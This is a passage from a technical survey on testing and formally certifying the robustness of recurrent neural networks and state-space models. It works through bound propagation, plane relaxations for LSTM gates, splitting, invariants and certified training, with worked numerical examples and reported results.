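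Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most thorough test on image networks of whether test suites with higher coverage contain more images that fool the network. They added a term to two standard attacks that rewards spreading activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, which raises coverage. By varying the term's weight, they generated 2,095 test suites. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the number of images that fooled the network, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

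Some of the negative correlations may come from the method. The added term competes with the attack, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test suites generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest, which don't use that term, and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fault detection in those either.

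They also found that raising coverage can make a test suite worse. In one network for handwritten digits, images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. They started with equal numbers of all ten digits and altered the images to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, so the suite tested a narrower range of answers than before. They don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against using it as the goal when generating tests.

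In the latest evaluation, Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on transformer language models. They examined whether coverage rises because an input makes the model fail or merely because the input is new, a distinction that earlier work had often blurred. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, then added either altered texts that the model still got right or altered texts that it got wrong. The texts it got wrong raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the altered texts it got right. This difference was statistically significant for several of the measures, so it is probably real, but it is too small to be of much use for finding faults. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%. The measures were better indicators of variety, and in 30 of 33 configurations they tracked how evenly a test suite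 covered the different categories.

These models have no recurrent state, so recurrence cannot explain the weak results. Averaging over tokens might explain part of them, since it discards the order of events here too. The experiment does not show how well a measure that kept the order would perform.

Neuron coverage on an unrolled network is a weak baseline for judging other methods. In Du and colleagues' experiments with DeepStellar, even random testing found more failures than DeepTest. Random testing and gradient-based attacks, given the same computing time, are fairer baselines for any new way of choosing tests.

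## Certifying robustness for inputs of a fixed length

A certificate can show that a network never fails on a perturbation set, which no amount of testing can do. When the input length is fixed, the analyst can unroll a recurrent network into a feedforward one and apply proof methods for feedforward networks. Most of these methods use bound propagation, which works step by step to compute ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network can take on the perturbation set.

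### Bounding a network that reads two inputs

Ko and colleagues introduce their method, POPQORN, with a simple recurrent network that reads two inputs:

a₁ = σ(W a₀ + U x₁ + b)

a₂ = σ(W a₁ + U x₂ + b)

F = V a₂ + d

Here a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the hidden states, σ is the activation function, and F holds one score per class. Each input may take any value within distance ε of its original value. The network is certainly robust if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The method finds an upper bound on one score as follows.

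1. Going forwards through the network, compute a range [l, u] for the number that enters each activation.
2. On that range, enclose the activation between two straight lines. If a ReLU's range contains zero, both lines can have slope u/(u − l), with the lower line through the origin and the upper line −lu/(u − l) above it. If the range doesn't contain zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line there, and nothing is lost.
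3. Start from the score and replace each activation in a₂ with one of its lines. Where its weight in V is positive, use the upper line. Where the weight is negative, use the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number turns a lower bound into an upper one.
4. Substitute the definition of what enters those activations. This brings in x₂ and a₁. Treat a₁ in the same way, and only the inputs remain: F ≤ c₁·x₁ + c₂·x₂ + k.
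5. Find the largest value of the right-hand side over the allowed inputs. Hölder's inequality states that c·δ is at most ‖c‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The bound is therefore the value at the original inputs plus ε(‖c₁‖_q + ‖c₂‖_q).

When ε limits the largest change to any one number (p = ∞), q is 1 and the method adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. Some allowed input always attains equality in Hölder's inequality, so step 5 doesn't loosen the bound. The looseness comes from the lines and from bounding two classes separately, since there may be no single input that produces both worst cases.

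A made-up network with three hidden neurons shows the calculation:

pₜ = ReLU(xₜ)

qₜ = ReLU(xₜ + 1)

rₜ = ReLU(qₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The output is r₂, and the answer changes if it reaches 1.25. The original inputs are 0.1 and 0, and each may move by 0.2, so x₁ lies in [−0.1, 0.3] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.2]. The numbers entering q₁ and r₂ are always positive, which makes r₂ equal to x₁ + 1 − p₁ + x₂. Only p₁ has a range that contains zero. Its lines have slope 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and because p₁ has a weight of −1, the upper bound on r₂ uses the lower line, 0.75x₁:

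r₂ ≤ 0.25x₁ + x₂ + 1

At the original inputs, the right-hand side is 1.025. Hölder's inequality adds 0.2 × (0.25 + 1) = 0.25, which gives an upper bound of 1.275, so the certificate fails even though r₂ can never exceed 1.2 and the network is robust. Plain ranges give an even looser bound of 1.5, because they combine the highest q₁, 1.3, with the lowest p₁, 0, although no single x₁ produces both.

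### How an early error spreads

The whole excess of 0.075 comes from the line under p₁. In a longer network it would reach the output in two ways.

Backward substitution multiplies the excess by the feedback weights and line slopes of every later step. If each step multiplies it by 1.2, an excess of 0.075 grows to 0.46 after ten steps and to 17.8 after thirty. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.026 after ten steps.

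The error also widens the ranges that the forward pass computes for later steps. For a ReLU whose range is centred on zero, the gap between the two lines is a quarter of the width of the range, so a wider range at step 2 means a larger error at step 2, which widens the range at step 3. Wider ranges are also more likely to contain zero, so more neurons cause error.

Networks that retain information for a long time are hard to certify even when they are robust, because the weights that preserve a useful signal also carry forward approximation errors in the analysis. A certificate covers only the length for which the network was unrolled, so a longer input needs a new calculation unless the analyst uses an argument that holds at every length.

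### Products of gates

An LSTM is harder to certify than a simple recurrent network because it multiplies pairs of values that both vary with the input. At every step, each unit multiplies the forget gate by the old cell state, the input gate by the new content, and the output gate by the tanh of the cell state. Each product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible values, so a pair of lines cannot enclose it.

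Ko and colleagues enclose the surface between two planes, each of the form αv + βz + γ, where v and z are the two varying quantities. Two horizontal planes at the surface's highest and lowest points always work, but tilted planes usually fit better. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), by Ryou, Chen and colleagues, points out that these surfaces are neither convex nor concave and that no formula gives the best planes. POPQORN searches for good ones by gradient descent. It then substitutes backwards as before, through the output gate, the cell state and the remaining gates, until only the inputs and the starting state are left.

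The method requires a lot of computation. An LSTM with 32 units that reads 14 inputs has 3 × 32 × 14 = 1,344 products, each with two planes. The planes depend on the ranges, which depend on ε, so the method has to recalculate them for every ε it tries. To find the largest radius it can certify, it raises ε after each success and lowers it after each failure.

Ko and colleagues took about 4 hours on a server with 16 GPUs to compute certified radii for 1,000 samples with LSTMs that read 4 frames, and a day with LSTMs that read 14. That is about 4 minutes of GPU time per sample for 4 frames and 23 minutes for 14. Two points are a poor basis for extrapolation, but at that rate of growth a single 256-word review would need roughly a day on one of these GPUs, which were already old in 2019. Simple recurrent networks needed much less computation, and all the experiments without LSTMs took about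 10 hours on one GPU.

The main test used networks that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 steps. The table gives average radii for simple recurrent networks with 64 hidden units, where ε limits the change to any one number.

| Steps | Certified radius | Change needed by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.296 | 14 |
| 7 | 0.013 | 0.266 | 20 |
| 14 | 0.009 | 0.327 | 38 |

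The smallest harmful change lies somewhere between the two middle columns, which are very far apart at 14 steps. The attack did not get easier as the sequences got longer, so the bounds probably became looser rather than the networks more fragile. LSTMs with 32 units had similar ratios, 13 at 4 steps and 16 at 7. These results were still a real advance because they were the first guarantees for such networks.

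### Better-fitting planes

*Cert-RNN* (2021), by Tianyu Du, Shouling Ji and colleagues, improved both kinds of enclosure. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* that it used tangents to fit the lines around sigmoid and tanh more closely, and treated the products of gates case by case. It also adopted the zonotope, a shape that describes several numbers as sums of shared uncertain terms. Unlike a box, a zonotope can record that p₁ and q₁ in the example above both depend on x₁. Lin and colleagues report that Cert-RNN outperformed POPQORN, but don't say by how much.

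Ryou and colleagues built a verifier called Prover, which replaces POPQORN's search for planes with linear programming. It samples points on the surface and finds the plane with the smallest total vertical distance from them. A plane that lies above every sampled point may still cut through the surface between them, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary to keep the method sound.

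Prover can also bound each product with a weighted average of several valid planes, adjusting the weights to widen the gap between the class scores. This can help because the plane that fits one product best doesn't always give the best bound on that gap. An average of planes that all lie below a surface also lies below it, so adjusting the weights can't produce a false certificate.

DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin and colleagues, fits the upper and lower planes together, whereas Prover fits them separately. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a truncated prism (a box with slanted ends), and DeepPrism chooses the planes to make this prism small. The prism's volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre, so a single linear program can minimise it. Many pairs of planes give nearly the same volume, and DeepPrism chooses among them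 those that tilt less, which keeps the surface area down.

Lin and colleagues compared three verifiers on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, at ε = 0.012 and with one upper and one lower plane per product. One of the verifiers was Zhang and colleagues' RNN-Guard, which appeared earlier as a training method. The last three columns show the percentage of inputs each verifier certified.

| Steps | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
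|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The gain in the first row may be exaggerated. Prover certified fewer inputs with one layer than with two, which is odd because an extra layer should make certification harder. The comparison also omits Prover's averaging of planes. When Lin and colleagues let both verifiers use several planes, DeepPrism did only slightly better and was slower.

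How finely the verifier divides each rectangle matters more. On the two-layer network at ε = 0.020, DeepPrism certified 18% of inputs when it divided each rectangle into two triangles, 54% with four smaller rectangles, and 64% with sixteen. The finest division took about 2.7 times as long as the coarsest.

The advantage also depends on the task. With single planes, DeepPrism certified at most three percentage points more than Prover on two sets of spoken words. On short film reviews, it certified 84% against Prover's 77% at ε = 0.05, and 59% against 48% at ε = 0.07. Those radii apply to word vectors, so, as described earlier, the ball around a word may not contain any other word.

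### Splitting a range at zero

The analyst can also remove the error completely at a few neurons, whereas better planes reduce it a little at every neuron. In the three-neuron example, the error came from a single range that contained zero, so the analyst can consider positive and negative values of x₁ separately. If x₁ is at least 0, then p₁ = x₁ and r₂ = 1 + x₂. If x₁ is at most 0, then p₁ = 0 and r₂ = x₁ + 1 + x₂. In both cases r₂ is at most 1.2, which is below 1.25. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the network is certified.

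Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, build a verifier on this idea and illustrate it with assumed numbers. A network reads two inputs, and two of its neurons have ranges that contain zero, [−0.04, 0.09] at step 1 and [−0.02, 0.05] at step 2. Bound propagation gives the correct class a score of at least 0.18 and its strongest rival a score of at most 0.21. Since 0.18 is below 0.21, the certificate fails.

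The verifier splits the neuron at step 1 and computes the bounds again in each branch.

| | Correct class, at least | Strongest rival, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | Fails |
| Neuron's input is positive | 0.23 | 0.19 | Passes |
| Neuron's input is negative | 0.27 | 0.17 | Passes |

Both branches pass, so the verifier can certify the input without splitting the other neuron. The neuron at step 1 is the better one to split because its error also passes through the later step and, if both neurons are ReLUs, the gap between its lines is 0.028, compared with 0.014 for the neuron at step 2.

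Each further split can double the number of branches, so the verifier can't split on every neuron. Lin and Hong rank the neurons by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one contributes to the score of the correct class. They keep the top five and split on the earliest of these first. They allow at most 31 splits, just enough to split on all five neurons in every branch. If any branch still fails, the verifier returns "unknown".

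For tanh and sigmoid, splitting reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and zero isn't always the best place to split. In their test on LSTMs, Lin and Hong instead chose the point that left the smallest total area between the new lines.

They tested the first 50 inputs of each dataset. For each input, they raised ε in increments of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds first failed to certify it, then checked whether splitting could certify it at that ε. In simple ReLU networks with 64 units, splitting certified 32 of 50 images read in 8 steps and 12 of 50 read in 32 steps. It certified 3 of 50 pen drawings of digits read in 45 steps. In LSTMs with 8 units, it certified 38 of the 49 inputs on which POPQORN had failed at 2 steps, and 15 of 50 at 7 steps.

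Each success in these counts means only that the certified radius grew by at least one step of 0.001, which may be a small part of the gap between the radius POPQORN can certify and the size of perturbation an attack needs. The decline in successes as sequences get longer is more informative. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence grows, and every split makes the verifier slower.

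Star reachability represents a network's possible values as star sets and, in its exact form, keeps every piece that splitting produces. A star set consists of a centre, some directions, and linear limits on how far a point may move along them. Multiplying a star set by a weight matrix gives another star set without any error, but a ReLU whose input range contains zero splits the set in two. Twenty such splits can produce about a million pieces, so in larger networks the analyst has to replace some of them with a looser enclosure. Tran and colleagues extended the approach to recurrent networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it among the methods in NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University.

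### One bound for all inputs

The methods above start from a particular input, but a Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs. It is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For example, suppose a classifier scores the correct class 0.5 higher than the runner-up, and the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Then no change to the input smaller than 0.25 can close the gap.

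Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute an upper bound on L for an unrolled network. Their method, RNN-SDP, uses the fact that the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so when a neuron's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the input did. RNN-SDP writes this as a quadratic inequality for every neuron at every step, and a solver finds the smallest L it can prove from all the inequalities together. RNN-SDP also treats the starting state as an input, so the bound covers errors in that state, which is useful for a controller that restarts its model often.

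They tested RNN-SDP on 100 simple recurrent networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. The proven bound was less than 1% above the greatest sensitivity that a gradient-based search found for sequences of one step, and about 30% above it for sequences approaching 100 steps. Random sampling would have been misleading, because even ten million random pairs of inputs gave estimates well below those of the search, and the gap widened as the sequences got longer.

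The gap of 30% at 100 steps is much smaller than POPQORN's factor of 38 at 14 steps, but the networks were much easier to analyse. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained their networks so that the recurrence shrinks differences at every step, which makes both real disturbances and errors in the bounds fade. The two studies also measured different things, and predicting water levels gives no count of certified inputs. The result still suggests that long sequences are manageable if the influence of earlier inputs fades quickly enough, but this doesn't help with tasks that require a long memory.

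### Certificates for edited text

In all these methods, the changed input has as many elements as the original, which rules out deleting or repeating a word. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) covers such edits with a method called ARC. The analyst writes rules such as "delete a minor word", "repeat a word" or "replace a word with a synonym", and limits how often each may apply.

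ARC groups the LSTM's hidden states by position in the original text and number of edits so far, and encloses each group in a box, so it doesn't have to go through the edited texts one by one. Suppose the rule allows at most two deletions. The group for word 10 and one deletion contains two sets of states: those where an earlier word was deleted and the LSTM has just read word 10, and those where word 10 itself was deleted. ARC computes both sets and draws one box around them.

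In a 256-word review there are 32,897 ways to delete up to two words, but ARC needs only three boxes per position, or 768 in total. It counts positions in the original text, so later words stay aligned after a deletion. However, merging states into a box loses the link between each edit and its state, so the box also contains states that no edited text can produce. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni therefore also train LSTMs to keep the answer the same across the boxes.

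Training of this kind can make even crude bounds sufficient. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to report whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, which requires it to remember the first word. An attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. Jia and colleagues certified all 1,000 test sequences using simple ranges, the least precise form of bound propagation. The task was artificial and the sequences had only 3 to 10 words, but the result shows that an LSTM can carry information across several steps and still be easy to certify. A verifier's success rate therefore depends heavily on the network's training, and comparing verifiers is informative only on the same networks.

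### Recurrent networks in the 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, would be a natural place to make such comparisons. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 3,618 test problems in 30 sets. Ladner and colleagues give the type of network for 26 of the sets, and none of those is recurrent. Judging by their names, two of the other four are variants of ACAS Xu, a set of feedforward networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The remaining two concern adaptive cruise control and a task called "smart turn".

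Some of the problems involve sequences but use networks without recurrence. In one set, a convolutional network predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts from a fixed window of sensor readings. In another, a separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, which a small feedforward network then classifies. The verifier analyses only the feedforward network, so a certificate does not cover how the language model processes the words.

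According to their descriptions, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which came first, third and fifth in the main track, can nevertheless handle recurrent networks. However, the competition provides no evidence of how well they do so. An analyst who wants to certify an LSTM has to rely on comparisons like those above, in which the developers of a new method usually choose the networks and run the older methods themselves.

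Lack of shared testing also makes bugs more likely to survive. A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly, and the competition regularly exposes such mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. To catch tools that declare a network safe when it isn't, one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, but those networks are also feedforward. Before trusting a certificate for a recurrent network, an analyst would do well to build a few similar tests, for example by training a small LSTM with a known weakness and checking that the verifier never certifies it as robust on the affected inputs.

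## Certifying robustness for inputs of any length

A certificate for a network unrolled over 20 steps doesn't cover step 21, where the answer may change. The people counter, for example, first fails at its eleventh event. Certifying one length after another never covers all inputs, because there is always a longer one.

To cover inputs of every length, the analyst looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that the network cannot leave on any allowed input. For the earlier toy update h → 0.5h + x, the range [−2, 2] is an invariant, because from any state in it the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and at least 0.5 × (−2) − 1 = −2. If the starting state lies in the invariant and the network gives the same answer from every state in it, the network is certain to give that answer for allowed inputs of any length.

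*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that verifying systems of agents whose networks have a memory, with no limit on the number of time steps, is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm always reaches a correct answer. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that it is also undecidable whether any input can lead a state-space model to an accepting state. This second problem becomes decidable if inputs have a maximum length or if the model computes with a fixed number of bits. Every real computer meets the latter condition, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete or harder, so an exact answer is infeasible for models of useful size. Practical methods therefore either return "unknown" in some cases or cover only certain kinds of recurrence.

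### The steady range of a single channel

Each number in the state of a Mamba layer, which researchers call a channel, follows the update h → ah + u with a below 1. Suppose first that a is always 0.9, that u lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and that h starts at 0. The state can be at most 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten. The limit r is the value that one more step leaves unchanged:

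r = 0.9r + 0.1, so r = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1

The range [−1, 1] is therefore an invariant, and the state never leaves it.

In Mamba, the decay a also depends on the input, so a perturbation set gives a range for a as well as for u. Xie and Alanwar describe each range by its centre and its radius. Write a_c and a_r for the centre and radius of the decay, a_hi for its highest value, and u_c and u_r for the centre and radius of u. The centre c and radius r of the state's range then follow

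c → a_c c + u_c

r → a_hi r + a_r|c| + u_r

The first term of the second line is the old uncertainty after decay, the second is the uncertainty about the decay itself, and the third comes from the new input. If a_hi is below 1, both lines settle:

c* = u_c/(1 − a_c)

r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi)

With a between 0.8 and 0.9 and u between 0.9 and 1.1, the centre is 1/0.15 = 6.67 and the radius is (0.05 × 6.67 + 0.1)/0.1 = 4.33. The steady range runs from 2.33 to 11. Its upper end is exact, since holding a at 0.9 and u at 1.1 drives the state to 11. The lower end is loose, because the state can settle no lower than 0.9/(1 − 0.8) = 4.5.

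The loss is larger in channels that decay slowly. For a between 0.98 and 0.999 and the same u, Xie and Alanwar calculate a steady range of −910 to 1,100, but the true range is 45 to 1,100. Tracking the two ends of the range directly, instead of its centre and radius, avoids this loss, and Xie and Alanwar do this for finite inputs.

A steady range describes the state only after a long input. In the example with the range from 2.33 to 11, the network starts at 0 and needs a few steps to enter the range. To cover short inputs too, the analyst needs an invariant that contains the starting state. The range [0, 11] works, because from any state in it, the next state lies between 0.9 and 11. But this range is wider, so the network is less likely to give the same answer for every state in it.

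### Inferring an invariant for a recurrent network

In an ordinary recurrent network, each number in the state affects all the others, and no such formula exists. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) search for an invariant automatically and use a verifier for feedforward networks for the rest. Their tool, RnnVerify, handles ReLU networks as follows.

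1. It turns each stored number into an ordinary input and adds one more input, t, for the time step. The result is a feedforward network about as large as a single copy of the cell, however long the sequence.
2. It proposes limits for each stored number that grow in proportion to time, from α₁(t − 1) to α₂(t − 1).
3. It asks the verifier whether a single step can break these limits. If so, they are too tight, and the tool loosens them.
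4. It asks the verifier whether any stored numbers within the limits lead to a wrong answer. If none do, the network is certified. If some do, the real network may never reach them, so the tool tightens the limits and tries again.

The running example is a network that adds each input to a running total and resets the total to 0 whenever it would become negative. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The tool can prove that the total stored before step t is at most 3(t − 1), so the output at step t is at most 3t, which is 15 at step 5. At step 6 the limit is 18, and six inputs of 3 produce exactly that. The claim that the output stays below 16 is therefore true only through step 5, and the analyst has to fix the number of steps in advance.

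Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with two, four or eight stored numbers per recurrent layer. They tested each network on 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, a total of 2,850 problems, and let each input number change by up to 0.01. RnnVerify certified 1,919 of the problems (67%). It took a median of 5.4 seconds per problem and at most 95 minutes. On a smaller network with a horizon of 180 steps, it finished in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours.

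These problems were easier than real speaker recognition. Each input was a single frame of 40 numbers repeated at every step, whereas real speech changes over time. A success also showed only that the runner-up could not overtake the speaker with the highest score, and one of the other 18 speakers might still have done so.

RnnVerify also certified fewer inputs at longer horizons, because its limits keep growing with time while the real values mostly do not. On the toy update h → 0.5h + x, the tightest upper limit of this form is 20 after 20 steps, although the state never exceeds 2. A constant limit would be much better here and would hold for any number of steps, but RnnVerify does not look for one. Jacoby and colleagues name more expressive invariants as the next step and leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* later used invariants to prove properties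 with no time limit.

### The wrapping effect

Even a good search fails if no invariant of the chosen shape exists. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number in the state its own range but does not record how the numbers vary together. Xie and Alanwar show what this can cost with a state of two numbers, p and q:

p → 0.6(p + q) + 0.5x

q → 0.6(q − p) + 0.5x

Each input x lies between −ε and ε, and both numbers in the state start at 0. Each update multiplies the state by 0.6 times the matrix (1, 1; −1, 1), which turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length to 85% of what it was. The effect of every input therefore fades, and the length of the state never exceeds about 4.7ε, however long the sequence.

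The box grows without limit. After the first step, p and q both equal 0.5x, so their difference is 0 and the first input has no effect on q at the second step. The true q is then at most 0.5ε. But the box records only that p and q each lie between −0.5ε and 0.5ε. It allows p = −0.5ε together with q = 0.5ε, which gives q a limit of 1.1ε at the second step. The radius of the box after t steps is

2.5(1.2ᵗ − 1)ε

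This is 13ε at step 10 and more than 22,000ε at step 50.

An upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has to be √2, or about 1.41, times as wide as the square. Each step shrinks the square to 85% of its width and then encloses it in such a box, so the width grows by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41, or about 1.2. Ramon Moore described this wrapping effect in the 1960s.

Using a disk as the enclosing shape removes the problem. A disk stays a disk when it rotates, so it shrinks by 15% at each step before the new input widens it again, and its radius never exceeds the same 4.7ε.

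### Three kinds of recurrence

Xie and Alanwar classify recurrent layers by how closely boxes track their possible states. Their examples include S4D, an older state-space model with fixed decays, and minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gate depends on the input but not on the state.

| How the state changes | Examples | What boxes do over time | What works better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number has its own decay between 0 and 1, which does not depend on the state | Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real numbers | Add no error of their own | Nothing needed over time |
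| Pairs of numbers turn and shrink at a fixed rate | S4D with complex numbers | Can grow without limit | Disks |
| The gates depend on the state | LSTM, GRU | Can grow while the true state contracts | Zonotopes and linear bounds, for a limited time |

In Mamba, each number depends only on its own past value, and the decay is never negative. The highest new value therefore always comes from the highest or lowest old one, and the information a box leaves out doesn't affect the result. This holds for given ranges of a and u at each step, but those ranges may be loose. In film review classifiers with ordinary training, the bounds overstated the effect of a tiny change by a factor of between 508 and 178,000. This factor fell by at most about 30% or rose by at most 6% when the text before the review grew from 256 to 4,096 words, so the recurrence was not the source of the looseness. In models trained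 for certification, the bounds overstated the effect only about twofold.

For the second kind, Xie and Alanwar analysed the same two trained networks once with boxes and once with disks. The boxes overstated the effect of a tiny change by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ on the review alone. The disks overstated it by a factor of 5,000 to 6,000 at every length, and the analysis with disks certified 89% of reviews in one network and 93.5% in the other, even after an unlimited context. Those figures are for changes of 10⁻⁸ to each input number, which are far smaller than the changes caused by swapping a word. A disk's radius can be up to π/2 times larger than necessary, but this imprecision does not build up over time.

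LSTMs and GRUs are the hardest case. A wider range for the state gives wider ranges for the gates, which can widen the next state further. Negative weights also make the box too wide, because influences that cancel in the network add up in the box. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two units whose true range shrinks in proportion to ε, but whose box settles at a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2, for every ε above zero.

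Their trained LSTMs and GRUs behaved in much the same way. After a change of 10⁻¹⁰ to a single word, the true effect faded on the median review, but the box reached half its greatest possible size after 25 to 44 words. Boxes could not certify any of the reviews, even with no context before them.

More detailed enclosures stay tight over more words. On most reviews, a zonotope built from 2,048 shared terms kept at least a tenth of its initial certified radius over up to 128 words in the GRUs and 512 in the LSTMs. CROWN, which encloses activations between straight lines much as POPQORN does, kept a tenth over 64 words on every review tested, but took nearly three minutes to compute each bound. Nobody yet knows whether an enclosure of fixed size can track the states of LSTMs and GRUs for inputs of every length.

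The feasibility of a certificate therefore depends on how well the enclosure fits the recurrence, which can't be predicted just from knowing that a model is recurrent. Boxes follow a minGRU, a gated recurrent network, as well as they follow Mamba. They fail completely on S4D with complex numbers, a state-space model, although disks succeed with the same weights. Even removing the dependence of the gates on the state may not help, since the constructed LSTM has constant gates and its box still fails because of negative weights in the recurrence. Before choosing a verifier, an analyst should write out what one step does to the state and look for a shape that this step roughly preserves.

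### Contexts that repeat without limit

A language model may read thousands of words before it reaches the text that matters, and an attacker may control some of them. Xie and Alanwar certify film review classifiers for a case where a 1,024-word passage appears any number of times before the review. The attacker can replace any word in the passage or the review with one of up to eight synonyms, and can change each copy of the passage differently.

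Every copy of the passage has the same word ranges, so each channel's range settles into a cycle that repeats with each copy. The analysis can compute this cycle from a fixed number of passes over one copy, just as the formula above gives the steady range of one channel. It then uses the first layer's cycle as the input to the second layer.

This yields two certificates. The first uses the cycle alone and covers only the limit of endless repetition. The second widens the ranges to include the starting state and covers every number of copies, including none. The ranges differ in the same way as [2.33, 11] and [0, 11] in the earlier example, but the effect is far greater. In ordinary trained models of the first kind, with changes of 10⁻⁸ to each input number, the first certificate held for between 84% and 93.5% of reviews and the second for at most 0.5%. This is because some channels in these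 models decay very slowly and move a long way between the starting state and the cycle, so a range that contains both is very wide.

The first certificate is less impressive than it sounds, because every actual input is finite. An analyst who needs a guarantee for deployed inputs has to use the second. It is at least fast, taking between 0.1 and 0.65 seconds per review on a single processor thread.

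### Training with unlimited contexts in view

Ordinary training for certification makes the problem worse in a way that is easy to overlook. It narrows the ranges that the analysis computes on the training texts, which in these experiments had at most 512 words. In Mamba and minGRU, a channel that decays slowly also takes in little at each step. A simple form of this is

h → ah + (1 − a)v

where v lies between −1 and 1. The steady range is [−1, 1] for every a. But starting from 0, the range after 512 steps is ±0.994 if a is 0.99 and only ±0.005 if a is 0.99999. Training can therefore make the ranges on its own texts almost disappear by slowing the channel down, without narrowing the range for an unlimited context at all.

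Xie and Alanwar tried two remedies. One adds the certificate for any number of copies to the training objective, so that slowing a channel no longer hides the problem. The other caps how long a channel can retain information, for example at a time constant of 512 words. The table gives percentages of 1,000 test reviews, averaged over three training runs, with synonyms allowed everywhere.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Certified, review alone | Certified, any number of copies |
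|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU, reviews only | 84.0 | 75.7 | 11.1 |
| minGRU, copies in the objective | 82.3 | 74.3 | 71.9 |
| minGRU, copies in the objective and cap of 512 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 72.2 |
| Mamba, reviews only | 82.1 | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| Mamba, cap of 128 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 72.1 |
| Mamba, copies in the objective and cap of 512 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| S4D with real numbers, reviews only | 81.3 | 72.4 | 59.7 |

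minGRU and Mamba models with ordinary training classified about 88% of reviews correctly, but the analysis certified none of the reviews as robust to synonym substitutions. Attacks reduced these models' accuracy to about 50%, so their true robustness is between 0% and about 50%.

In the minGRU models, the first remedy raised the share of reviews certified for any number of copies from 11% to 72% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same remedy combined with a cap left two of the three Mamba runs below 78% accuracy. The Mamba runs varied so much that the 46.1% in the table is only a rough indication of what training on reviews alone achieves.

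Part of the gain comes from forgetting. After 4,096 more neutral words, the models with both remedies retained no detectable trace of the review. A model that forgets everything after a few thousand words is easy to protect against long contexts but of little use for tasks that need a long memory. On a separate memory task, only a cap at twice the required memory span preserved the certificates while keeping the model's memory within five points of ordinary certified training.

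The certificates also depend heavily on the repetition. When the context could be any sequence of words from a chosen set, the analysis certified 76% of reviews for minGRU and 86% for Mamba with a set of one word, but none for either model with a set of eight. Real contexts contain far more than eight different words. The models were also small, with two layers 64 numbers wide, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to large pretrained models.

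Xie and Alanwar fixed their predictions before the main runs and list those that failed. Their first training study missed its targets, with accuracies of only 62% to 68%, and they stopped it. In that study, every LSTM and GRU trained for certification gave the same answer to almost every review. They had also expected the boxes of ordinary LSTMs and GRUs to widen at least tenfold as the context grew, but the boxes had already reached their full size within the review, a more complete failure than they had predicted.

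### A bound for every input to a Mamba layer

All these certificates concern changes to a particular review. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, instead ask how far a small change to any input can ever move the state. They have financial data in mind, where updates to the list of buy and sell orders arrive in an endless stream. They write the update of one number in Mamba's state as a weighted average:

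h → ah + (1 − a)c

Here c is the value towards which the current input pulls the state. If the state starts between −M and M and c always lies in that range, the state stays there, so the range is an invariant. But this limits only the size of the state, so the states of two runs with slightly different inputs could still drift as far as 2M apart.
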